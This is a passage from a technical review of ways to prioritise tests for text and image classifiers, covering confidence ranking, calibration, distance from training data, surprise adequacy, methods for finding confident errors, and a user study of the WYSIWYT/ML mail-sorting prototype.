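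This is probably because a classifier's current confidence doesn't show what has changed. If the classifier was unsure about a message last week and still is, that message comes near the front of the list even if the update didn't affect it. A mail program could keep the old classifier and compare it with the new one, but for Srinivasan and Raphael's method somebody would also have to supply correctly labeled inputs.

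### Ranking and calibration

Sorting tests by confidence can work even when the confidence values are inaccurate, because it uses only their order. Suppose a classifier gives all its correct labels a confidence between 0.97 and 0.99 and all its wrong ones a confidence between 0.90 and 0.96. The confidence in the wrong labels is far too high, but sorting from lowest to highest still puts every failure first.

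Rescaling the confidence values doesn't change which inputs a user would choose to test, as long as the values stay in the same order. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each permitted label and a separate confidence score. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for that score as (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), where p is the top probability and K is the number of labels. With four labels, a top probability of 0.40 becomes a confidence score of 0.20. When the number of labels is fixed, ranking inputs by this score gives the same list as ranking them by top probability.

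Calibration is a stronger requirement, because the confidence values themselves have to be right. If they are, labels with a confidence of 0.6 fail more often than labels with 0.9, so sorting puts the less reliable group first. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a classifier can also achieve zero calibration error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the mailbox, all 200 messages would then have a confidence of 0.85, which would be correct on average but wouldn't help the user decide which message to read first.

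If confidence values are calibrated and vary between messages, the user can estimate how many failures to expect as well as choose which messages to judge first. The expected number of failures in a set of messages is the sum of 1 − p over the set, where p is the confidence for each message, so ten messages with an average confidence of 0.45 should contain five or six. Uncalibrated values only help the user choose which messages to judge first. Calibration matters more if the program displays the values, since people may use them to decide which labels to accept.

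### Language models as classifiers

A language model that sorts messages using a written description can provide a confidence value in several ways. The simplest is to ask the model for one along with the label, such as "cars, 90%", which is called stated confidence. Another is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same label.

A program can also compute confidence from the probabilities that the model uses to generate text. Language models write in short pieces called tokens, and they compute a probability for every possible next token. The program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that make up each permitted label, then divides each product by the total for all the permitted labels. If the products for the four topics are 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the total is 0.40 and the confidence in the top label is 0.50.

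*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared these approaches on eleven openly available models and five text collections, including 20 Newsgroups. It measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence is no help, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. With the two weakest models excluded, computed confidence averaged 0.74 to 0.77, while stated confidence and repeated questioning averaged 0.57 to 0.66.

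Users would notice the difference. In a mailbox with 30 errors among 200 messages, the average error would be at about position 56 in the list with an AUROC of 0.76, about position 77 with an AUROC of 0.64, and about position 100 in a random order.

The best-calibrated method in these averages was worse at ranking than the basic computed method. It had the model answer, then choose one of five phrases, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 15 percentage points, compared with about 22 for the computed method, but the AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.76. Stated percentages did little better, at 0.66. Cook and Song think the phrases most likely scored below the percentages because there were only five to choose from. A developer who picked the method with the smallest calibration error would give users a worse list of messages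 to test than the computed method would.

Other results are less favourable to computed confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested the model Qwen3-32B on four text collections and found an AUROC of 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.62 for computed confidence. Cook and Song had found the opposite for the same model. The two teams used mostly different texts and different formulas for computed confidence, and either could explain the disagreement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that how researchers compare the two kinds of confidence can change which looks better, even when the model's answers are identical. For images, *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports little difference when the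 model Gemma-3 labelled microscope images of bowel tissue. Stated confidence scored about 0.70 and computed confidence 0.67 to 0.69.

Stated confidence is often far too high. In the language models that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examined, it exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on average. Users could still rank inputs by stated confidence if a model overstated it equally for every answer. But in the worst cases in that audit, the model stated high confidence even though its token probabilities were spread over many options. Ranking by stated confidence would therefore hide the inputs that users should test first.

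Studies also disagree about the calibration of models built specifically to classify. Cook and Song found Jev generally better calibrated than ordinary language models, while *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that ordinary models were better calibrated. Ranking matters more than calibration for choosing tests, and Cook and Song found that Jev and the best open model ranked almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.802.

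Another practical drawback of stated confidence is that many inputs get the same value. On 872 film reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values and gave more than half the reviews exactly 95%. The 205 least certain reviews shared at most five values, so a user with time for ten tests would probably have to choose among dozens of tied reviews. Weighting each digit of the stated number by its token probability produced at least 630 different values in every collection and raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.67. However, some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. A program that relies on one of them can still sort by stated confidence, but it needs another way to break ties.

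## Choosing tests by distance from the training data

A list sorted by confidence is less useful when the classifier's confidence values are inaccurate. A program can also choose tests without these values, by comparing each input with the training set and suggesting the most unusual inputs first. Kulesza and colleagues call these "oddball" messages. The assistant is more likely to mislabel a message when the training set contained no similar messages to learn from.

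Distance is more useful for testing a classifier than for testing most other software, because a classifier's labels usually change more gradually as its inputs change, and its training set shows what a typical input looks like. Groce and colleagues point out that two nearly identical inputs can make an ordinary program do very different things, so the distance between inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour.

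Inputs unlike the training data tend to be misclassified more often, but there are exceptions. A classifier may correctly label a message full of unfamiliar words that also mentions motorcycles ten times, and it may mislabel a message about towing a motorcycle behind a car even if dozens of training examples resemble it.

### Average cosine distance

To measure distance, the program turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. In the simplest version, each entry is the number of times the word appears. The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is

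d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The distance is 0 for two messages that use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 for two messages with no words in common. Message length doesn't affect the distance, so pasting a message's text in twice would leave it the same distance from every other message.

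Groce and colleagues averaged the distance from each input to every training example and put the largest averages first. Suppose the vocabulary is "engine", "oil" and "ferry", and the training set has only two messages, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The program has two inputs to rank:

| Input | Distance to (1, 1, 0) | Distance to (1, 0, 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
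| (1, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The user judges (0, 1, 1) first because it contains a word that neither training message has, while (1, 1, 0) is a copy of one of them. Groce and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, and got almost identical results.

For the 200-message mailbox and its 120 training examples, the program would compute 24,000 distances. A random sample would again reduce the work, but cosine distance also allows an exact shortcut. The program scales every training vector to length 1 and averages them into a vector m. It also scales each input x to length 1, and the average distance from x to the training examples is then 1 − x · m. In the example, m is about (0.85, 0.35, 0) and x is about (0, 0.71, 0.71), which gives 0.75 again. The average distance therefore measures how much an input differs from a blend of all the training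 examples.

### Rare categories and nearest neighbours

The blend is a problem when some categories are much larger than others, as with the folders in the Enron emails. Suppose one of 100 training messages is about sailing and shares no words with the other 99. A new message that is almost a copy of it has a distance of about 0 from that message and 1 from the others. Its average distance is about 0.99, so it goes near the top of the list, even though the training set contains a nearly identical message.

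Nearest-neighbour distance uses only the closest training example. The sailing message would have a distance of about 0 and go near the bottom of the list. It may belong higher, because a single example may not be enough for the classifier to learn the category. Also, if one training example is a garbled message, any new garbled message like it will look familiar. Using the distance to the fifth-closest example, for example, reduces this problem, but then a category with only one example looks unfamiliar again.

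Neither distance depends on the label the classifier assigns. If the assistant files a message under cars, but the closest match in the training set is a motorcycle message, the label is probably wrong. Ranking by either distance would still leave the message until late in testing, because it is close to the training data. Srinivasan and Raphael's comparison included a method that does use the label. It puts all of an input's features on a common scale, finds the nearest training examples, and prioritizes inputs whose label has little support among them.

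### Messages without informative words

Groce and colleagues tested a simpler way to find unusual messages, which is to look for those that lack the words most useful for telling the topics apart. They measured usefulness by information gain, the amount by which knowing whether a word is present reduces uncertainty about the label. The uncertainty is the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of messages with each label. The information gain of a word w is

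IG(w) = H(label) − [P(w) H(label | w) + P(no w) H(label | no w)].

The mailbox's training set has 30 messages on each of four topics, so H(label) is 2 bits. Suppose a word appears in all 30 religion messages and in no others. The messages that contain it all have the same label, so their entropy is 0. The other 90 messages are evenly split among three topics, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The word's information gain is therefore 2 − (0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1.58), or about 0.81 bits. A word that appears in every message has a gain of 0.

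The program finds the 20 words with the highest gain, counts how many of them each message contains, and puts the lowest counts first. Kulesza and colleagues reason that a message with none of these words may not contain enough information for the assistant to classify it by topic. Very short messages will often come first because they contain so few words. The count can only range from 0 to 20, so many messages tie, and the simulation broke ties at random.

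### Results in the 2014 simulation

Both orderings found significantly more failures than random choice in all six configurations of the simulation. Average distance came first for naive Bayes on the Enron emails and second to confidence in the other five configurations. Missing words gave the smallest improvement over random choice. Average distance and confidence both still worked well when the researchers kept only one document from each group of similar ones.

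Groce and colleagues do not explain the Enron result. The uneven folder sizes may be part of the reason, since averaging favours emails from small folders, which give a classifier few examples to learn from. But the support vector machine learned from the same emails, and confidence ranked first for it, as usual. Naive Bayes also tends to be overconfident, which may have made its confidence a worse guide to errors.

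For the missing-word result, Groce and colleagues chose the 20 words using the whole collection, which required labels that a real user's program would not have. Kulesza and colleagues' prototype used only the messages the assistant had learned from.

### Distance inside a neural network

Comparing word counts works reasonably well for measuring the distance between texts, but comparing photos pixel by pixel does not, because moving a jar slightly to the left changes a large share of the pixels without changing what the photo shows. Researchers therefore measure the distance between the neural network's activations, which are the numbers its units, or neurons, produce for each input. Together, an input's activations form a vector. Two photos of the same kind of object should produce similar activations, especially in the network's later layers.

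Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, introduced two scores based on these vectors. The likelihood-based score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training examples around an input, so an input in a sparse region gets a high score. For classifiers, Kim and colleagues used only training examples to which the network gives the same label as the input, because a photo may be unusual for a cat even if it isn't unusual for the training set as a whole.

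The distance-based score is one distance divided by another. The first is the distance from the input to the closest training example with the same predicted label. The second is the distance from that example to the closest one with a different label. For instance, if a photo labelled "cat" is 2 units from its nearest cat, and that cat is 4 units from the nearest dog, the score is 0.5. If the dog were only 2.5 units from that cat, the score would be 0.8, and the photo would move up the list. A high score can therefore mean that an input is unfamiliar, that it lies near another category, or both.

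The trust score, from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018), is similar but does not need the network's activations. The method removes the most isolated training examples of each label, which may be outliers. It then divides the input's distance to the nearest remaining example of any other label by its distance to the nearest one of the predicted label. A score below 1 means the input is closer to an example of another label, so a user would judge the inputs with the lowest scores first.

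Kim and colleagues wanted a set of tests to cover a range of surprise scores, not just the highest ones. They warned that an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photos. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), however, used surprise to rank inputs, on the grounds that a network may not be well prepared for a surprising one.

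### How well these scores find errors

Weiss and Tonella ranked inputs separately by the distance-based surprise score and by the top probability. The table shows the APFD, which is higher when errors come earlier in the ranking and is about 50% for a random order.

| Collection | Distance-based surprise | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Clothing photos | 76.7% | 86.4% |
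| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 61.2% | 70.8% |
| Film reviews | 66.2% | 73.5% |

Surprise was better than random choice but worse than confidence on all four collections, and also on corrupted versions of them, such as those with blurred images or misspelled words. It was also much slower, taking more than 17 minutes to rank the digits, compared with about a second for the top probability. The likelihood-based score did worse than surprise, and on CIFAR-10 it did no better than a random order.

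Li and colleagues found that surprise methods performed close to random on most collections. But they used these methods to select inputs across a range of scores, as Kim and colleagues proposed. That selection includes familiar inputs by design, so the result shows little about ranking by surprise. The same study tested distance more fairly with DATIS, which checks how well nearby training examples support the predicted label. On DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia entries in 14 categories, DATIS scored 95.7%, against 90.7% for the top probability. It scored lower than the top probability on the other five unaltered collections.

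Li and colleagues' own combined method, which did best overall, gave distance less weight than closeness to a boundary. The weight for distance was 0.2 on five collections and 0.01 on the sixth, which had 100 categories and few training examples of each. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) also combines an input's neighbours with the classifier's output. In an experiment on credit-card defaults, the method generally lowered the scores of mislabelled inputs, most sharply where there were many similar training examples. Distance information can therefore expose errors on familiar kinds of input, provided the method also uses the neighbours' labels.

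One study gives strong evidence for choosing tests by distance. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing tests for classifiers of digits, film reviews and Android apps, in 22 settings. Each method chose between 50 and 200 inputs at a time. Out of an average of 125 inputs, distance-based surprise found an average of 105 errors, the Gini score 59 and random choice about 16. Surprise was in the best group in 21 settings. In the other, which used the smallest digit network, surprise found 45 errors and the Gini score found 69.

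The gap is largest for classifiers with only two labels, which account for 15 of the 22 settings. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so about half of the least certain labels are still right if the confidence is calibrated. In one setting, where a network classified film reviews as positive or negative, the Gini score found 63 errors in 125 reviews, almost exactly half. Surprise found 119, so reversing the label on every review it selected would have made about 95% of them correct. This is a remarkable result for a score computed from the same network's activations, and other researchers should try to reproduce it.

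This result doesn't necessarily contradict Weiss and Tonella, who also used film reviews and a similar type of network. APFD covers the whole list, while Zhang and colleagues counted errors only among the reviews selected, which were at most 1,000 out of 25,000. A score could place several hundred errors near the top of the list and still rank the rest badly. Only the top of the list matters to a user with time for ten tests.

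Zhang and colleagues also grouped the errors by similarity, treating each group as a separate fault. Across all the classifiers, the errors in tests chosen by surprise fell into about ten groups on average, compared with seven for tests chosen by Gini score. But on the film reviews, the 119 errors found using surprise fell into only two or three groups, while the 18 found by random choice fell into nearly four. Someone who judged the reviews picked by surprise would therefore see many failures but might learn about fewer kinds of problem.

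Choosing tests by the likelihood-based score, which is closer to a pure measure of unfamiliarity, often found no more errors than choosing them at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute the distance-based score's success to the fact that it detects inputs near a boundary. These findings, and the small weight that distance received in Li and colleagues' method, suggest that being unlike the training data is a fairly weak sign of error in neural networks. Comparing an input's distance to its own label with its distance to other labels works better.

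### When the training data is unavailable

All these methods need something from the training set, which most users don't have. The maker of a mail program could build the ordering into it, but storing and searching the training examples may be impractical. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that calculating surprise did not scale to the amount of data at the camera maker Axis Communications. The company wanted research on using representative subsets instead.

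Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cut the time needed to compute surprise adequacy scores by up to 97% with a more efficient program. They also found that the scores can depend heavily on random choices made during training. A user could therefore get quite different lists of tests from two networks trained on the same examples.

Some distances can be calculated from a summary of the training set, so once the maker has produced that summary, the program can score new inputs without the original examples. For average cosine distance, the summary is the single vector m. Another surprise score uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average training example, allowing for how much each activation normally varies and which activations vary together. In Weiss and Tonella's comparison, the Mahalanobis score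 did somewhat worse than the distance-based score but took about a minute on the digits instead of 17.

A summary doesn't solve the problem for a language model that follows written instructions, because there is no set of "cars" messages to measure from. The model learned from so much varied text that almost any ordinary email resembles some of it, but the user's categories may be unfamiliar. If someone files messages about electric bicycles under motorcycles, the model may misclassify an ordinary message about an electric bicycle because its instructions don't mention this convention.

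### Using the user's own examples

One alternative is to measure distance from the messages the user has already judged. Kulesza and colleagues' prototype did something similar. It checked whether an assistant was still reliable by tracking whether the assistant was now labelling messages unlike those its user had tested. A program could use the same comparison to choose the next test. It would suggest the unjudged message whose nearest judged message is farthest away, and recalculate after each judgement.

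Nearest-neighbour distance works better here than average distance. If a user has judged nine messages about cars and one about religion, another religion message would have a high average distance from those ten, despite being similar to one already tested. Distances based on word counts would also treat "bike" and "motorcycle" as unrelated. A separate language model could avoid this by turning each message into a vector that reflects its meaning, and it wouldn't need access to the classifier. *TopoMap* (2025) likewise uses only features of the inputs to divide them into regions, so its method is largely independent of the classifier.

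Inputs far from the user's examples are unlike those the user has checked, but the classifier may still have learned to handle them. There is little reason to expect that choosing tests by distance will find more failures than choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues tested a related method, which uses a separate network to select inputs that differ from one another as much as possible. It found about 16 errors on average in the 22 settings, the same as random choice. Choosing by distance would help users test a broader range of inputs, which Hong and colleagues' participants often failed to do when they chose their own tests.

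The missing-word ordering can also work without a training set if the user supplies the words. Groce and colleagues mention this possibility but did not include it in their simulation. The owner of the mailbox might list words such as "engine", "helmet", "Windows" and "church", and start with the messages that contain none of them. A list of 20 words takes a few minutes to write, and it works just as well with a language model as with naive Bayes because the ordering doesn't depend on the classifier. The quality of the list would depend on how well the user knows which words distinguish the topics in their mail.

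## Finding errors the classifier is confident about

Counting failures treats them all alike, but users are better prepared for some than for others. If a mail program displays a confidence of 0.45 next to a label, the user has a reason to check it, but a wrong label with a confidence of 0.98 comes with no warning. Many researchers call these confident errors "unknown unknowns".

Confident errors are even harder to notice in systems that use confidence to decide which cases people review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a design with two thresholds, in which the software accepts or rejects high-confidence cases automatically and sends only the ambiguous ones to human reviewers. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but they never see the cases that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

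Even a well-calibrated classifier makes confident errors. Suppose 150 of the 200 messages in the mailbox have a confidence of 0.96 and the other 50 have lower confidence. About six of the 150 labels should be wrong, but a user who starts with the lowest confidence and has time for ten tests won't reach any of them. Testing ten of the 150 at random would give only about a one in three chance of finding an error.

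These six errors may be more useful to the user than six errors near the top of the list. Groce and colleagues point out that a confident error can reveal a larger problem with the training set or with an assumption built into the classifier.

### Results above a confidence of 0.5

Groce and colleagues analyzed confident errors separately in the 2014 simulation. They took the most accurate classifiers, which were trained on 2,000 documents, and counted only failures with a confidence above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 to avoid an arbitrary definition of "confident". A failure below 0.5 is no surprise, because a confidence that low means the label is probably wrong by the classifier's own estimate.

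Sorting by confidence usually found the most failures overall, but it was ineffective for inputs with confidence above 0.5. Sorting by average distance from the training data or by lack of informative words did better in some configurations. The table shows which of these two orderings found significantly more confident errors than random choice.

| Collection | Support vector machine | Naive Bayes |
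|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Distance, at every threshold | Missing words, at some thresholds |
| Reuters | Distance, at every threshold | Neither consistently |
| Enron | Neither consistently | Distance, at every threshold; missing words, at some |

Distance therefore beat random choice throughout the range in three of the six configurations. Groce and colleagues had not expected either ordering to find confident errors, because both prioritize outliers, on which a classifier should have low confidence. They attribute the result to the difference between unusual and ambiguous inputs. An ambiguous message lies near a boundary between topics, so the classifier's confidence is low. An unusual message can lie far from both the training examples and any boundary, so the classifier may label it with high confidence despite having been trained on nothing like it.

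Naive Bayes can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the phrase "does anyone know anything about" is twice as common in messages about computers as in those on each of the other three topics. Counted once, the phrase would raise the probability of "computers" from 0.25 to 2/5, or 0.40. But naive Bayes counts the five words as independent evidence, so if each is twice as common in computer messages, the probability rises to 32/35, or about 0.91.

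Testing the messages farthest from the training data worked poorly for naive Bayes on 20 Newsgroups. Groce and colleagues suggest that the newsgroups overlap so much that most failures come from ambiguity, while messages far from the training data often fall well within the correct topic. Testing typical examples, or messages full of informative words, didn't help either, even though both strategies tend to select messages that the classifier labels with high confidence.

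### The Mission Aviation Fellowship message

One message from Groce and colleagues' trial with real users shows how much the ordering can matter. Its sender asked the religion discussion group about an organisation called Mission Aviation Fellowship, but the assistant labelled the message "computers". It was among the five failures that participants found least often, probably because it is very short and recognising the topic takes some outside knowledge.

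| Ordering | Priority, from 0 to 1 | Found the failure | Did not find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.14 | 9 | 15 |
| Distance | 0.58 | 11 | 14 |
| Missing informative words | 1.00 | 19 | 4 |

The assistant was very confident in its label, so ordering by confidence gave the message a low priority. Ordering by distance gave it a medium priority, since it was fairly similar to other messages about computers. That similarity may be because people in computer groups often ask for help in the same words. Checking the labels of its nearest neighbours might not have helped, since they could well have supported the wrong label. But the message contained none of the 20 informative words, so it came first in the ordering based on those words.

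This is good evidence that one ordering can place an error near the end of the list while another places it near the top. It doesn't show that missing words are generally the best guide to errors the classifier is confident about. A message announcing a church's used-car sale might contain many informative words about cars, and an ordering based on missing words would then place it near the end.

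The counts also need some caution because they add up to 72, although only 48 people took part. Some people must therefore appear more than once, and Groce and colleagues do not explain why. Anyone who had already seen the message would have found it easier to judge. Groce and colleagues say they cannot claim to have statistically validated the advantage for confident errors with real users, because such errors are too rare in test sets of a reasonable size.

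### Challenging people to find confident errors

People can also suspect an error for reasons that no ordering of the inputs reflects. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to act on such suspicions. Their example was a company that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If the classifier labels a hateful page as harmless, the company may never find out.

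Random checks are a very inefficient way to find errors the classifier is confident about. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A random sample of 20,000 pages would include about 20 hateful ones, of which the classifier would miss about one. Reviewers would also have to go through about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

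Attenberg and colleagues instead asked untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to submit web pages that the classifier would get wrong. The first version worked poorly because workers had to wait up to several hours for a human judge to check each page. The researchers then showed the classifier's label immediately, but workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easier to find. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the labels were wrong.

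The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid more for errors made with higher confidence, up to 50 cents. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample drawn equally from every confidence band. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors workers found, while most of the errors in the sample were near the decision boundary.

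The percentages don't compare effort fairly, because workers could see the classifier's label before deciding whether to submit a page. The 27% therefore leaves out any pages they tried and discarded. The classifier's high confidence in many of the errors is more persuasive than the percentages. Attenberg and colleagues also found that a new model could learn regularities in the errors, which suggests that workers had discovered whole kinds of page that the classifier got wrong.

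People testing a classifier on their own mail can use the same idea without being paid. They could think of messages that the assistant might confidently misfile, such as church notices with no obviously religious words, and search the mailbox for some. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) makes this task more specific. Its software learns readable rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, and workers look for examples that fit a rule but get the wrong label. Looking for such examples could counteract the habit of testing only inputs that one expects the classifier to get right.

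### Finding more than one kind of error

Inputs similar to a known confident error are likely to contain more errors. An earlier method by Lakkaraju and colleagues searched for these automatically by grouping inputs by their features and confidence, asking for judgements on inputs from different groups, and gradually concentrating on the groups with the most errors. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that this rewards finding the same problem repeatedly. In a test on photos of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors found by Lakkaraju's method were striped cats near a cage.

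Bansal and Weld's alternative gives credit for how much of the collection the errors help to explain. For each input x, the program takes the classifier's confidence c(x) and multiplies it by x's similarity to the closest confident error found so far. The total score is

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, s),

where the maximum is over the errors s already found. Suppose x has a confidence of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to a known error, so it contributes 0.72. Another error with a similarity of 0.7 adds nothing for x, while one with a similarity of 0.95 adds 0.135. Finding a near-copy of a known error therefore earns little, and finding an error in a new region that contains many inputs earns a lot.

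Bansal and Weld tested the method on three text collections and the cat and dog photos, using existing labels in place of a human judge. It scored 24% to 46% higher than the earlier method, and reached about 61% of the score of a search given every error in advance. But they devised the score themselves, and the earlier method was not designed to maximise it.

A reply, *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), disputes the benefit of the coverage-based search. On the same four test sets, choosing the least certain inputs consistently scored higher than that search, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported.

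These test sets contained only labels above a confidence threshold, so the simple search conflicts less with the 2014 results than it seems to. A user could do something similar by hiding every label below, for example, 0.8 and checking the rest from the lowest confidence up. The user would then find errors just above the threshold first and those at 0.99 last.

### Describing a group of inputs

A user who suspects that a classifier fails on some kind of input may not have enough examples to check. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that finds them. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching photos from a collection of five billion. For some of the photos, the user marks the classifier's output as right or wrong, or the photo as off-topic. The tool then looks for more photos that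 match the description and resemble the failures. A language model suggests other descriptions to try.

Forty people used AdaVision for 15 to 20 minutes and also used a version that did not adapt to their answers. They found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive version. Twelve of them found at least two distinct groups of failures with it, compared with one person using the non-adaptive version. They discovered, for example, that a commercial system missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

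The descriptions found with AdaVision also helped find failures in new photos. One image classifier failed on 28% of new photos matching these descriptions, compared with about 1% of photos retrieved with a plain description of the same objects. However, every participant had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related field, so an ordinary user might not do as well. Gao and colleagues also counted all failures, including those where the classifier had low confidence.

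Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, asked less of people. Their tool shows a photo beside others from the same category and visually similar ones, and a person judges how unusual it is. The researchers and crowd workers judged 10,000 photos this way and considered 1,925 atypical. On average, three commercial image services included the right label in their top five guesses for 18% of the atypical photos and 27% of the typical ones.

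People's sense of what is unusual therefore helps predict where a classifier will fail, but far from perfectly. One classifier seemed to recognise canoes by the water around them, so it labelled a surfer "canoe". It also correctly labelled an unusual firefighting photo, apparently because of the smoke. In a separate experiment, 50 crowd workers used each of four versions of the tool. The version with all the comparison photos had the highest average accuracy on atypical photos, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

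Imagining who will use the system can also suggest where it might fail. *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) tested a tool in which designers describe a user and a situation, mark the objects they expect the system to recognise in a photo, and compare these with its output. The participants were eight designers and two product managers, and seven of the ten had designed AI products before. They took about six minutes per photo with the tool and five with a standard model page. When using the tool, all ten wrote down ideas for handling failures, while none did so with the standard page. The study did not count confident errors, so it supports the tool's usefulness for design more than its ability to find such errors.

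In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025), people or a language model explained a classifier's confident errors and then wrote new examples based on the explanations. In one case, a program replaced "sad" with "dejected" in a sad message, and the classifier labelled the result "positive" with a confidence of 0.94. The explanation was that the classifier had trouble with less common words, which suggested trying "despairing" as well.

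Retraining on examples written by people reduced confident errors by 15.8%, and retraining on the language model's examples reduced them by 22.4%. People did better on some tasks that were closer to everyday intuition. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which current models far surpass, so the gap may now be wider. These results measure how well retraining fixes errors, but a user could also use such examples as tests. The language model would suggest inputs the classifier might get wrong, and the user would judge whether the classifier's label was correct.

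Lippmann and colleagues counted a wrong label as a confident error if the classifier's confidence was at least 0.65. A calibrated classifier would be wrong about 35% of the time when its confidence is 0.65. Many of these errors may therefore be much less surprising than the ones that *Beat the Machine* rewarded most.

### Combining the signals

Since different orderings miss different errors, Groce and colleagues hoped to combine them by weighted average or vote, but tested neither. The Mission Aviation Fellowship message suggests a problem with both. Its three priorities average 0.57, so a message with a priority of 0.6 on every ordering would rank above it. Only one of the three orderings gives it a high priority, which would count against it in a vote.

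The program could avoid this by suggesting the top message from the confidence list, then from the distance list, then from the missing-words list, and repeating the cycle. A message would need a high priority on only one list to reach the user early, although ties could still delay it. However, a user with time for ten tests would judge only three or four of the lowest-confidence labels, where testing usually finds the most failures.

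In tests, the methods of Li and colleagues and of Srinivasan and Raphael, which combine signals, generally found errors sooner than methods using confidence alone, but the results don't show whether this holds for confident errors in particular.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measures performance at high confidence for inputs that belong to none of the classifier's categories. A recipe would be such an input for the assistant, which would have to file it under one of its four topics. The method uses another check in addition to the classifier's confidence. It rejected 375 of 388 unknown-category inputs that a confidence rule had accepted with high confidence in a collection of aircraft photos, and 189 of 281 in a collection of bird photos. A stricter setting rejects more unknown inputs but also lowers accuracy on known ones. The check runs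 without a person, but a mail program could use a similar one to choose which confident labels to show its user.

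## How much guided testing helped users find failures

An ordering only helps if people look at the messages near the top and judge them correctly. Kulesza and colleagues tested this with real users by building WYSIWYT/ML, a program named after the WYSIWYT method for spreadsheets, with "ML" for machine learning. They published the results in 2011, and Groce and colleagues reported the same trial again in 2014, alongside their simulation.

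### The screen

The program shows a list of messages, each with the topic the assistant gave it. Every untested message has a green square beside it, and a stronger green means a higher priority for testing. A small picture inside the square shows the reason for the priority. The confidence version uses a pie chart of the topics' probabilities, so equal slices mean the topics are equally likely. The distance version uses a fishbowl, which is fuller when the message is less like the training set. The missing-words version shows the number of informative words in the message, from 0 to 20.

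The user can test any message, whether or not its square is bright, by marking its label right, maybe right, maybe wrong or wrong. A question mark undoes the choice. Instead of marking a label wrong, the user can pick a better topic from a list, which the program counts as rejecting the old label and approving the new one. The program then copies the user's judgement to similar messages with the same label, using grey marks. A bar at the bottom shows how many labels have been marked, counting both the user's marks and the program's.

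An early version re-sorted the list after every mark, which could make messages disappear from view just as their priorities changed. The researchers changed it to re-sort only when the user clicks a column heading, and added a column showing each message's last two states. The brightest squares are therefore scattered through the list if the user leaves it in date order.

### Ten minutes with each version

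None of the 48 participants was studying computer science or had taken more than an introductory course in it. Each used all three guided versions and an unguided one, with ten minutes and a different set of 200 messages for each. The researchers varied the order of the versions so that practice and tiredness would not favour any of them. The assistant was 85% accurate, so it mislabelled 30 messages in every set.

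| Version | Mean failures found (of 30) | Helpfulness (of 7) | Participants' sense of success (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Distance | 10.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Missing words | 10.0 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| Unguided | 6.5 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

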